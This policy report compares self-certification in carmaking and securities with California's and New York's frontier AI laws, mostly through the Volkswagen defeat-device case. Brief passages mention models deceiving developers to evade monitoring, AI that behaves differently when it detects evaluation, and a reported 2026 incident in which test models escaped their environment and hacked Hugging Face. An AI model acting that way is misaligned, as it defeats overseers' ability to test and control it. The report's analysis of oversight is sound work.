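# Self-certification in other industries as a precedent for state frontier AI laws

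## What do the state AI laws let companies certify for themselves?

In self-certification, a company formally states that it meets a rule or holds a legal status, and the authorities accept the statement without prior proof. Regulators have worked this way for decades. A carmaker tests its own vehicles and sends the results to the regulator, a listed company tells investors about its risks, and a factory estimates how much pollution it releases. Officials may check afterwards, but the company can go ahead in the meantime.

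State laws on the most powerful AI systems are now much alike. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report certain accidents. Each developer also decides for itself whether the law covers it, an arrangement called self-determined coverage in this report. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank AEI, counts three such laws, including Illinois's, which adds an audit requirement.

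The long record of self-certification by carmakers, listed companies and factories shows how often false statements were made, how they were discovered and what deterred them. How much of that record applies to AI depends on what a developer certifies and to whom.

### Why regulators take a company's word

The usual reason for letting companies certify themselves is that they know more than the state. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) make this case for AI in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice. Frontier developers hold much of the technical expertise, so they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies then verify their claims. The slogan "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after he vetoed a stricter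 bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

Cost is the other standard reason for self-certification. An agency that oversees thousands of factories cannot keep an inspector in each, so it collects reports from all of them and visits a few. This argument is weaker for frontier AI. Few companies train models on the scale that the two laws cover and also take in more than $500 million a year, so a state could in principle send someone to each. But it lacks people who could judge what they found there. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the first full-time hire for New York's new AI office only in September 2026, as WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reported, though staff at the state's financial regulator were already working on the law.

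AEI defends mandatory disclosure as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. A formal statement also helps prosecutors, because the state can win by showing that a company's account of its conduct was untrue, rather than having to show that the conduct was dangerous.

### Four kinds of statement

Companies certify four kinds of statements. A status statement determines whether a rule applies to the company, for instance because of its size. A performance statement reports how a product did on a test. In a conduct statement, the company claims to follow its own plan or procedure, and in an incident statement, it tells the authorities that something has gone wrong.

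In practice, these claims differ in how an outsider could catch a false one. An outsider can retest a car, but an investigator needs documents or witnesses to check whether a company followed its procedure in the past. Claims about status and incidents are hard to check because a company that decides it falls outside a law, or that an accident does not meet the definition, usually files nothing. The regulator then cannot tell whether the company honestly had nothing to file or is hiding something.

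### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) classifies companies by the computation used to train their models and by their revenue. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun training one and intends to exceed that threshold. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that had, together with its affiliates, gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

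A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would take about 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, and 30,000 such chips would take a little over three months. The developer's own logs record how many chips ran, for how many days and at what speed.

Applying the thresholds takes judgement, too. The statute does not mention computing used for abandoned runs or for generating training data with another model. It counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, but does not define control, so it is unclear whether a start-up must count the revenue of a technology giant that owns a large minority stake in it. Because intention matters, whether the law covers a company in the early weeks of a training run can depend on its internal plans.

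No clause in California's SB 53 requires a developer to register or to show how it decided whether the law covers it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, a law firm's comparison of the two statutes, notes that SB 53 has no equivalent of New York's disclosure statement. The closest provision requires a developer to notify the state if it chooses to meet the incident-reporting rules by following an approved federal standard. Otherwise, a company reveals that it considers itself covered only when it publishes a safety plan or submits a risk summary. A company that has decided the law doesn't cover it sends the state nothing to check.

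The legislators saw this difficulty and told California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the law's definitions. The department must consider how well people other than the developer can verify which developers the definitions cover, but it can only recommend changes. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. The legislature removed that power, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

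A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document that sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain types. These types include expert-level help with a biological weapon and a model's escape from its developer's control. The framework must address ten topics, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the use of outside assessors and the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The developer decides what to write on each topic, so it certifies its conduct against rules it wrote itself. It must review the framework yearly and can change it, but it must publish the new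 version with a justification within 30 days of any material change.

A developer that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model must publish a transparency report with it. A smaller frontier developer's report need only cover basic product information, such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies.

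Both documents contain performance statements. A carmaker reports a figure that falls above or below a legal limit, but SB 53 sets no limit, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures. The developer chooses the thresholds that determine whether its model has passed. It may also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material from what it publishes, provided it describes and justifies the redactions as far as it can and keeps the unredacted version for five years.

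Any frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public may also submit reports, but the office is required to review only those from developers.

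The definition is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes also counts. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer initially decides whether it demonstrates that. An earlier draft was broader, and the committee's analysis lists the narrowing to actual harm among the changes that answered opponents' objections to the bill.

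In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the incident fell outside the disclosure rules in California's SB 53. OpenAI disclosed it anyway, then asked California to broaden the law.

**False statements.** Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere but careless claim is not protected. However, many claims may count as reasonable on technical questions where experts disagree.

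On a plain reading, the ban does not cover status statements. If a company falsely tells a journalist that its model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, it has made no claim about catastrophic risk or its framework. If the truth comes out and the company is large enough, the state can penalise it for failing to publish a framework, but apparently not for the false statement.

**Enforcement.** Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, and only large frontier developers face them. They can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for failing to publish or send a required document, making a forbidden statement, failing to report an incident or breaking their own framework. The maximum was $10 million before the bill's late amendments. A developer that trains above 10^26 operations but earns less than $500 million must still report incidents and must not mislead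 anyone about catastrophic risk. However, it faces no civil penalty for breaching either duty. Whether the state can fine a company therefore depends on the company's revenue, and the company is the first to judge whether it meets the revenue threshold.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, complained that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and that detecting violations would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues instead describe the law as empowering government to verify, but the statute's wording better supports ARI, since no clause provides for inspections. The legislature dropped a provision that would have required independent audits from 2030, though in its 2026 session it set up a separate framework for independent AI auditing, as WilmerHale's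 *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes.

SB 53 relies more on insiders. It bars a frontier developer from punishing an employee who reports a violation to the Attorney General, if that employee's job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. This special protection may not cover employees who know facts that help determine whether the law applies to the developer, such as an accountant who knows the revenue figure or an engineer who knows only how many chips a training run used. California's general whistleblower statute still protects them.

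### New York's RAISE Act

Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies much of SB 53 almost word for word, including the thresholds, the definition of an incident and the good-faith exception. The required frameworks are nearly identical (Morrison Foerster describes them as identical), but a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each of the ten topics, while a California framework need only describe how the developer "approaches" them. If a court gives weight to that difference in wording, a vague plan will be riskier in New York.

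Some of New York's other changes also leave the company less discretion. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has, which makes it harder to gain time by delaying the determination. A developer also needs the state's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule for internal risk summaries. On the other hand, the act has no whistleblower protections. It also applies only to models that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and a company must judge for itself whether it meets that condition.

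New York's main addition is the disclosure statement. From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file at a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator. The developer must also pay a share of the office's costs and renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the filed information changes materially. The office must publish a list of developers that have filed. It opened its online portal on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

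New York's filing rule is a clear advance on California's law. A covered company that doesn't file breaks a specific rule, and anyone can read the list of filers and ask why a company is missing. Sharing the office's costs among filers may also help a little, because each pays more when fewer companies file and so has a reason to point out a rival that hasn't.

The act requires the statement to give the developer's names, addresses, principal owners and three contact people. It does not require training compute or revenue, the two figures that determine whether a company has to file. A filer therefore declares its status without giving the figures behind it, and a company that does not file makes no statement about its status. Bot Mutiny also points out that neither the act nor the state's announcement names any company that the law covers, so the public has no list of expected filers to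 compare with the actual ones.

New York could close part of this gap without new legislation. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and a separate clause lets the office write rules and consider further reporting duties, so the office could add compute and revenue to the form. It may need revenue figures anyway, since the act divides the office's costs among large developers pro rata without specifying the basis, and revenue would be an obvious one. But the office would get these figures only from companies that fill in the form. To find the others, it would have to question companies that believe, or claim to believe, that the act does not apply to them, and it is not obvious that its rule-making power allows this.

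After notice and a hearing, the office may charge a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected, plus any assessments it owes. A company that failed to file for a full year would owe $365,000 in penalties, less than a thousandth of the revenue threshold for a large developer. The good-faith exception does not cover this penalty, so a company that miscounts honestly could still be charged. Because of a drafting error, the clause applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines.

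The Attorney General can sue separately, for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The grounds match California's. They include failure to transmit a required document, so they probably cover a missing disclosure statement too, and a company that files nothing could face these larger penalties as well as the daily one. The legislature cut these maximums, too, to a tenth of their earlier level, which Morrison Foerster gives as $10 million and $30 million.

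### Each duty and its nearest precedent

The table pairs each duty with the older practice that resembles it most. The match is closest for status, because a factory checking whether it is big enough to have to report its pollution does much the same thing as an AI developer counting operations. It is loosest for risk assessments, because older industries usually had an official test or limit and AI developers have neither.

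| Duty | Kind of statement | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether the law applies | Status | No filing | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years; public list of filers | Businesses that decide whether a size-based rule covers them |
| Publish a transparency report (large developers add risk-assessment results) | Performance | With each new or substantially modified model | Same | Carmakers' tests of their own vehicles |
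| Send summaries of risk from internal use | Performance | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Factories' estimates of their own pollution |
| Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Conduct | Yearly review | Yearly review; description "in detail" | Industrial operators' self-written safety plans |
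| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk or the framework | Conduct | Good-faith exception | Good-faith exception | Listed companies' disclosures to investors |
| Report critical safety incidents | Incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Factories' reports of their own accidental releases |

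## How did Volkswagen certify cars that broke the rules, and was it alone?

Volkswagen's diesel fraud is the best-documented case of a carmaker certifying its own vehicles dishonestly. From 2009 to 2015, the company sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States that met the limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx) only during tests. NOx damages the lungs and helps form smog.

### How a car gets its certificate

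Nobody may sell a new car in the United States without a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The applicant supplies nearly all the evidence, though this isn't pure self-certification because the agency issues the certificate. The steps below follow EPA's *Motor Vehicle Emissions and Fuel Economy Compliance (Renewal)*, a 2020 filing on the programme's paperwork.

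The maker sorts its models into test groups that share an engine design and emission controls. It picks a lightly used car to represent each group and tests it in its own laboratory on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place. The driver follows a published schedule of speeds. The main schedule imitates city driving and lasts 1,874 seconds. Four others cover highway driving, hard acceleration, hot weather with the air conditioning on, and cold weather.

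Emission controls wear out, so the maker also ages a car, or its critical parts, to the end of the car's official useful life. It measures how much emissions have risen and adds the increase to the result for the newer car. For example, if the limit is 0.07 grams of NOx per mile, a car that emits 0.04 grams when nearly new and 0.02 more when old passes with 0.06.

The maker then submits its results with a signed application, which must describe and justify every auxiliary emission control device, meaning any part or program that senses conditions such as temperature or speed and adjusts the emission controls in response. Many of these devices are legitimate, since an engine sometimes needs protection from damage. But a device that weakens the controls in normal driving, without one of a few permitted reasons, is a defeat device, and the EPA won't certify a car that has one. Volkswagen's applications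 included a promise about its cars' emissions "to the best of the Volkswagen Group's information and belief". That qualification has much the same effect as the good-faith exception in the two AI laws.

EPA staff review the file and retest 10% to 15% of the vehicles at the agency's laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan. This is a back-check, in which a second inspector repeats a measurement to see whether the first report was true. California's Air Resources Board (CARB) issues a separate approval for cars sold in that state. The maker must also test some customers' cars, at around 10,000 and 50,000 miles, and report the results.

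### How the software recognised a test

Volkswagen's engineers started work on a diesel engine for the American market in 2006. In its plea agreement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that supervisors soon realised they could not design an engine that met the new NOx limit and also attracted enough buyers. Engineers borrowed an idea from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, and wrote software that detected when a car was following a speed schedule used in official emissions tests. The engine then switched to a "dyno mode" that met the limit. Otherwise it ran in a "street mode" with much weaker emissions controls, and emitted NOx at up to 35 times the limit.

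Audi's cars with the larger 3.0-litre engine sprayed a urea solution into the exhaust to break down NOx. Audi cheated by having the software inject less of it on the road than during tests. Using less solution let Audi fit a smaller tank, which left more room in the boot, and let drivers go longer between services.

Some engineers objected, and in November 2006 they explained the software to a supervisor in charge of engine development, who told them to carry on and, in substance, not to get caught. In 2012 exhaust hardware began to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in dyno mode on ordinary roads, which put too much strain on the exhaust system. When they took the problem to two supervisors, both told them to destroy the document they had used to explain it.

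For the repair, engineers had the cars start in street mode and switch to test mode only when they recognised a test. They made that recognition more precise by adding a check for whether the steering wheel was being turned, since nobody turns it on a dynamometer. Volkswagen installed the new version in cars already on the road during routine maintenance and told regulators and owners that the update was an improvement.

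The EPA's retests used the same speed schedules as Volkswagen's own tests. The detection probability, meaning the chance that someone discovers a given false statement, would therefore have been close to zero even if the agency had retested every car Volkswagen submitted. In *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018), an audit by the EPA Office of Inspector General, agency staff gave two further reasons for missing the fraud: diesels made up too small a share of American cars to merit special attention, and Volkswagen had not disclosed the software as the rules required. The second reason is weak, because a company that installs a defeat device is very unlikely to disclose it. Outside experts told the auditors that they had expected the risk to Volkswagen's reputation and the size of American penalties to be enough to deter the company.

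Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, applies the term to AI models that behave differently when they detect an evaluation.

### How outsiders found it

The discovery began with a small research contract. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, wanted to know how European diesels sold in America performed on real roads, and West Virginia University bid for the work. Slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), the team that did the research, date the first contact to November 2012. The team proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000. Thiruvengadam (2019), a team member, later said serendipity had played a major role.

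The university's engineers put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them over five routes in California, including highways, city streets and a mountain road. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported that Vehicle A exceeded the NOx standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and Vehicle B by a factor of 5 to 20. The university later confirmed that both were Volkswagens (WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015).

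CARB let the team test the same two cars on a dynamometer at its laboratory. The cars emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams of NOx per kilometre there, about half the limit or less. They should have been even cleaner on the road, because the road tests began with warm engines, while the laboratory cycle included a cold start, when emissions are normally highest.

Vehicle C stayed at or below the standard on every route except the mountain road, where its emissions were about ten times the limit. It served as a rough control, showing that a diesel could meet the American limit in most ordinary driving, so neither the test equipment nor diesel technology explained the other two cars' results. Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they confined their conclusions to the three cars. They had measured exhaust and could not inspect the software.

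Volkswagen employees learned of the findings in March 2014. In April, an internal task force briefed a supervisor on the per-car fines the company might face if regulators discovered the device. Supervisors then decided to conceal it while appearing to cooperate. CARB, working with the EPA, ran further tests and asked increasingly specific questions. On 1 October 2014, Volkswagen staff blamed driving patterns and technical problems, and the company kept offering explanations and supposed fixes into the summer of 2015.

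The regulators could refuse permission to sell new cars, a power that California's AI law does not give the state over AI models. When they threatened not to certify the 2016 models, Volkswagen's supervisors asked for a briefing. On 18 August 2015, the supervisors approved a script for the next day's meeting with CARB that was meant to conceal the cheating and win approval for the new cars. An employee disobeyed the script and told the officials that some cars treated emissions differently on a dynamometer than on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted to a defeat device on 3 September, and the EPA made the case public with a notice of violation on 18 September.

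The 3.0-litre cars took longer to catch because CARB at first accepted Audi's word. In January 2015 CARB told Volkswagen that it would not approve the 2016 models until Audi confirmed that they did not share the problem. Audi employees falsely confirmed this on 24 March, and CARB approved the cars the next day. That autumn CARB began looking for defeat devices in its own tests. On 2 November CARB (2015) wrote to Volkswagen that the tests had found evidence of one. Volkswagen publicly denied it the same day, but Audi admitted it to the EPA on 19 November.

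Meanwhile, about 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees had deleted thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered. A regulator relying on files alone would have had a much harder case.

### What the fraud cost Volkswagen

Volkswagen began planning the deception in 2006, and the first cars with the software were 2009 models. The university's results came about five years after the first sales, and the public notice came another 18 months later.

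The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, from January 2017, gives the main sums. Volkswagen paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties and claims. Two earlier settlements, worth $14.7 billion and $1 billion, dealt with the cars on the road and the environmental harm. The four sums total $20 billion, or roughly $34,000 per car. Only $4.3 billion of that, about $7,300 per car, was punishment in the narrow sense. The total excludes most of what the company paid abroad.

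Volkswagen also had to accept an outside monitor and to test its cars on the road with the same kind of portable equipment that had exposed it.

### The other American cases

The EPA had already brought a case against Volkswagen in 1974 for failing to disclose two devices that altered the emission controls on about 25,000 cars. The EPA Office of Inspector General lists further cases against General Motors, Ford, Honda, Toyota and Chrysler between 1973 and 2003. The largest case involving altered emission controls covered 470,000 General Motors cars with undisclosed fuelling software.

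Days after the 2015 notice, the EPA told all carmakers that it might now test any vehicle under any conditions that drivers could reasonably be expected to meet. It began to vary the standard test schedules, invent new ones and measure emissions on the road. Carmakers still tested their own cars, but they could no longer know how the EPA would check their results. In January 2017 the agency accused Fiat Chrysler of using a defeat device in diesel Jeeps and Ram pickups. *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars*, by Besch, Chalagalla and Carder of the West Virginia team, describes laboratory and road tests of five of these vehicles.

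Cases against Daimler and the engine maker Cummins followed. The table also includes two cases involving a different kind of false result. Hino, a truck maker in the Toyota group, altered test data and sometimes made it up without running a test. Hyundai and Kia overstated fuel economy.

| Company | Vehicles or engines | Main penalties | Did the company admit guilt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai and Kia | About 1.2 million cars, model years 2012–2013 | $100 million civil penalty (2014), plus emission credits worth over $200 million | No |
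| Volkswagen | About 590,000 diesel cars, 2009–2016 | $4.3 billion criminal and civil (2017) | Yes |
| Fiat Chrysler | About 100,000 diesel Jeeps and Ram pickups, 2014–2016 | $305 million civil (2019); about $300 million criminal (2022) | Its US subsidiary did, in the criminal case |
| Daimler | About 250,000 Mercedes-Benz diesel cars and vans, 2009–2016 | $875 million civil (2020) | No |
| Cummins | About 630,000 engines in Ram pickups, 2013–2019 | $1.675 billion civil (2024) | No |
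| Hino | Over 105,000 diesel engines, 2010–2019 | About $1.6 billion in criminal fine and forfeiture (2025) | Yes |

The last column matters when counting frauds because a defeat device is illegal whether or not anyone meant to cheat. The EPA accepts that some result from poor design or from engineers who did not understand how engine parts interact. Volkswagen, Hino and Fiat Chrysler's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to conspiracy. Daimler and Cummins faced serious allegations and paid large settlements, but they admitted nothing, so their cases do not establish intent.

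Hyundai and Kia skewed an input to the laboratory test. The dynamometer used in that test has to resist the car as the air and the road would. Its setting comes from a coast-down test, in which a driver lets the car roll to a halt on a track and records how quickly it slows. The two companies ran these tests in favourable conditions and used the best results instead of the average. The results understated the resistance on their cars, so the official mileage was too high, by one to six miles per gallon on most of the affected models.

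The EPA caught the companies through audit testing in 2012, after owners had complained about their mileage. The audit worked because the agency checked the companies' figures itself instead of using them to set its test rollers, which would have reproduced the error, and because the cars had no software to detect the test.

### Japan's self-audits

Japan's scandals also involved safety tests. In April 2023 Daihatsu, a small-car maker owned by Toyota, admitted after a whistleblower's report that it had rigged side-impact tests. That December, an independent committee reported 174 irregularities across 25 kinds of test, the oldest from 1989. In some crash tests, engineers had set off the airbags with a timer because the sensor meant to trigger them was not ready. The committee blamed extremely tight development schedules. Daihatsu stopped shipments of every model.

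The transport ministry then ordered 85 other companies with vehicle approvals to search their own records. By June 2024, five had reported misconduct: Toyota, Honda, Mazda, Suzuki and Yamaha. That is about 6% of the companies asked, and it may be the closest figure the industry has to a misreporting rate, meaning the share of statements that are false or missing. It is a poor estimate because it counts companies rather than certifications and relies on another round of self-reporting. When ministry inspectors visited Toyota that summer, they found irregularities in seven models beyond those the company had reported.

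Some of these violations made the test harder to pass. In one rear-impact test, Toyota used a heavier barrier than the rules specified and argued that the car had met a tougher standard. The certification was still false, because Toyota had not run the test it claimed to have run. But if a regulator counts such cases together with the airbag timers, it will overstate the danger to the public and learn little about who was trying to deceive it.

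### How common was cheating?

The American cases suggest that a small share of vehicles had defeat devices. Volkswagen, Fiat Chrysler, Daimler and Cummins together account for about 1.6 million vehicles with alleged or admitted devices, equal to about 1% of the roughly 165 million new cars and light trucks Americans bought from 2009 to 2019. This figure excludes undetected devices. The rate was far higher among diesels, which all four companies were selling and for which the NOx limit was expensive to meet.

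Europe, where diesels once made up about half of new sales, looks much worse. ICCT (2014) assembled on-road data from 15 recent diesel cars over 97 trips and more than 140 hours of driving. Their NOx emissions averaged about seven times the European limit. The study appeared nearly a year before the Volkswagen scandal, and most of the European data came from members of the working group then drafting an on-road test for the European Commission. So regulators already knew that cars were much dirtier on the road than in the laboratory, but they did not know why.

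In 2023 the ICCT reviewed evidence from government tests, independent tests and roadside sensors that measure the exhaust of passing cars. It called emissions "suspicious" above one threshold, where a defeat device was probably present, and "extreme" above a higher one, where a device was almost certainly present. Depending on the data set, 77% to 100% of tests and models showed suspicious emissions, and 40% to 75% showed extreme emissions. The ICCT estimated that about 19 million diesel cars with suspicious emissions were still on the road in the European Union and Britain, including about 13 million with extreme emissions.

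Those numbers are not a count of frauds, because high emissions can come from a deliberate trick, a faulty part, or controls that were only good enough for the official test. The ICCT inferred from exhaust emissions that a car had a defeat device, without examining the software, and it applied a definition that the European Union's highest court had only recently spelled out. The ICCT is probably right that most of these cars contained something the court would now forbid, but for many models nobody has established whether the makers knew at the time that it was forbidden.

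### Exploiting a weak test

European law gave carmakers many ways to lower their official emissions figures without committing fraud. The old laboratory test used gentle acceleration and mild temperatures, and carmakers could test the lightest version of a model, fitted with low-resistance tyres. They could also declare a carbon dioxide figure up to 4% below the one they had measured. As companies got better at using these allowances, the gap between official and real-world carbon dioxide emissions grew from about 8% for cars sold in 2001 to about 39% for those sold in 2017, by the ICCT's estimate.

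The legality of NOx software was less clear. Many makers programmed their engines to reduce exhaust cleaning outside a temperature range known as a thermal window, and relied on an exception for protecting the engine. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a Volkswagen program that cleaned the exhaust fully only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius. The court held that the exception does not cover a device that reduces cleaning for most of the year. Volkswagen had installed the program as part of the update meant to remove its original cheating software, and Germany's vehicle authority had approved it.

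This history shows no clean line between honest and dishonest certification. A company whose product detects the test and switches modes is lying, while one that tunes its product to the test may be accurately reporting a number that means little. The effect on the public breathing the exhaust can be similar, but a ban on false statements covers only the first company. Frontier AI developers choose their own tests as well as running them, so accurate but uninformative results are likely to be a larger problem than lies under the AI laws.

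### What changed in Europe

The European Union changed both the emissions test and how compliance is checked. From September 2017, new models had to pass an on-road test with portable equipment as well as a laboratory test, and the requirement was extended to all new cars in September 2019. Legislators initially allowed on-road NOx emissions of up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit. They cut that to 1.43 times for new models from 2020, and later to 1.1 times. Roadside measurements in European cities have since shown that diesels approved under the road test emit far less NOx than earlier diesels.

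A stricter laboratory cycle replaced the old one over the same period. The gap between official and real-world carbon dioxide emissions shrank sharply and then began to grow again. The ICCT estimated that the gap among German drivers was about 8% for cars registered in 2018 and 14% for those registered in 2022. The European Commission now has better data, because new cars must record their own fuel use. For cars registered in 2021, it found that real-world emissions were about 24% above the official value for petrol cars and 18% above it for diesels. The ICCT and Commission figures come from different methods and cover different drivers, so comparing them does not show a trend.

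Plug-in hybrids do much worse, emitting about 3.5 times their official value in the Commission's data for 2021. The campaign group Transport & Environment calculated that those registered in 2023 emitted nearly five times theirs. Their makers need not have falsified anything, because the official formula assumes that owners charge the battery and drive on electricity far more than they do. That error would be much harder to see without the fuel meters.

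The EU made market surveillance, meaning checks on products already on sale, compulsory in September 2020. Before that, a carmaker could choose which national authority approved its model, and the approval held across the Union with little further checking. Each member state must now test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 registered in the previous year. The Commission can run its own tests and fine a maker up to €30,000 per car. The sample is tiny, but every car of a given model runs the same software, so testing one or two can expose a defeat device in hundreds of thousands, as the university in West Virginia did with two Volkswagens.

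### Courts and enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Ten years after the scandal, courts were still hearing diesel emissions cases. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud and sent two of them to prison. In October 2025 the High Court in London opened a trial of claims against Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault and the maker of Peugeot and Citroën, which were test cases for about 1.6 million owners. The companies denied using defeat devices. Much of the argument concerned thermal windows and similar programs, so the court had to decide at what point tuning an engine becomes cheating.

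The United States has loosened its rules, though less for NOx than for greenhouse gases. In February 2026, EPA rescinded the finding that underpinned its greenhouse gas limits for vehicles (*Final Rule*, 2026). That ended the related testing and reporting but left standards for pollutants such as NOx in place, according to Mondaq's *EPA rescinds greenhouse gas endangerment finding*. In May, EPA (2026) proposed delaying newer emission standards for cars and vans by two years, to model year 2029. The certification system continues, and in January EPA (2026) sought approval to keep collecting makers' emissions data.

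The EPA has also handed some certification to industry. It now accepts approvals for aftermarket parts, which owners fit after buying a car, from a programme run by the Specialty Equipment Market Association, the parts makers' trade body.

Prosecutors have also pulled back from some criminal cases over defeat devices. Some news reports linked the change to cases like Volkswagen's. Van Ness Feldman's *Important legal and policy developments continue to reshape compliance* questions that link because the available quotations from the Justice Department's memo seem to concern devices that people install after a vehicle is sold, and a carmaker that lied to get its certificate could probably still face charges.

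## How often are securities disclosures false?

Counts of defeat devices leave out the ones nobody found, but researchers have tried to estimate both detected and undetected securities fraud at American listed companies. The best-known estimate is that about one in ten large companies commits securities fraud in a given year, and that only a third of such frauds are detected.

### Who writes, signs and checks the reports

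A company that sells shares or bonds to the American public must publish truthful information about its business, its finances and the risks to investors. It writes the reports itself, mainly an annual report with audited accounts and quarterly reports with unaudited ones. The figures below exclude companies small enough to be exempt from these duties.

Congress tightened the rules after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, *Public Law 107–204* (2002), requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that they have read each annual and quarterly report and that, as far as they know, it contains no untrue statement of an important fact and no misleading omission.

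On its own, the phrase "based on such officer's knowledge" would protect an executive who deliberately avoided learning about problems. Section 302 partly prevents this by requiring the same executives to certify that they have designed internal controls that bring important information to them, and that they have evaluated those controls within the past 90 days. Internal controls are the procedures that keep a company's figures accurate, such as having a second person approve each payment. The executives must also confirm that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any serious weakness in the controls.

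Section 404 adds a yearly report in which managers assess whether the controls work, and the outside auditor must attest to that assessment. Under Section 906, an executive who certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules faces up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison, or up to $5 million and 20 years if the false certification was wilful. California's AI law, by contrast, penalizes the developer but not its executives personally.

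The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reads annual reports after companies have published them. It must review each listed company at least once every three years, and it keeps secret most of its criteria for choosing companies for extra reviews. The SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019) warns that a review does not guarantee that a disclosure is complete or accurate.

The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Improved Documentation and Guidance Can Help Strengthen Corporation Finance's Disclosure Review Program* (2025) reports that the SEC's disclosure review programme had just under 300 employees to cover more than 7,400 companies, and had recently lost about a tenth of its staff. In two years, they completed 6,695 reviews of annual reports while also screening thousands of documents for share offerings and mergers. Most reviews covered only the financial statements and related disclosures,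 and two of the nine industry offices completed no full reviews in that time.

SEC reviewers can spot a gap or contradiction in a filing and write to the company about it, but they can't distinguish a plausible false figure from a true one just by reading the filing. By contrast, when the EPA checks a carmaker's results, it runs the car on a dynamometer.

### Estimating what nobody caught

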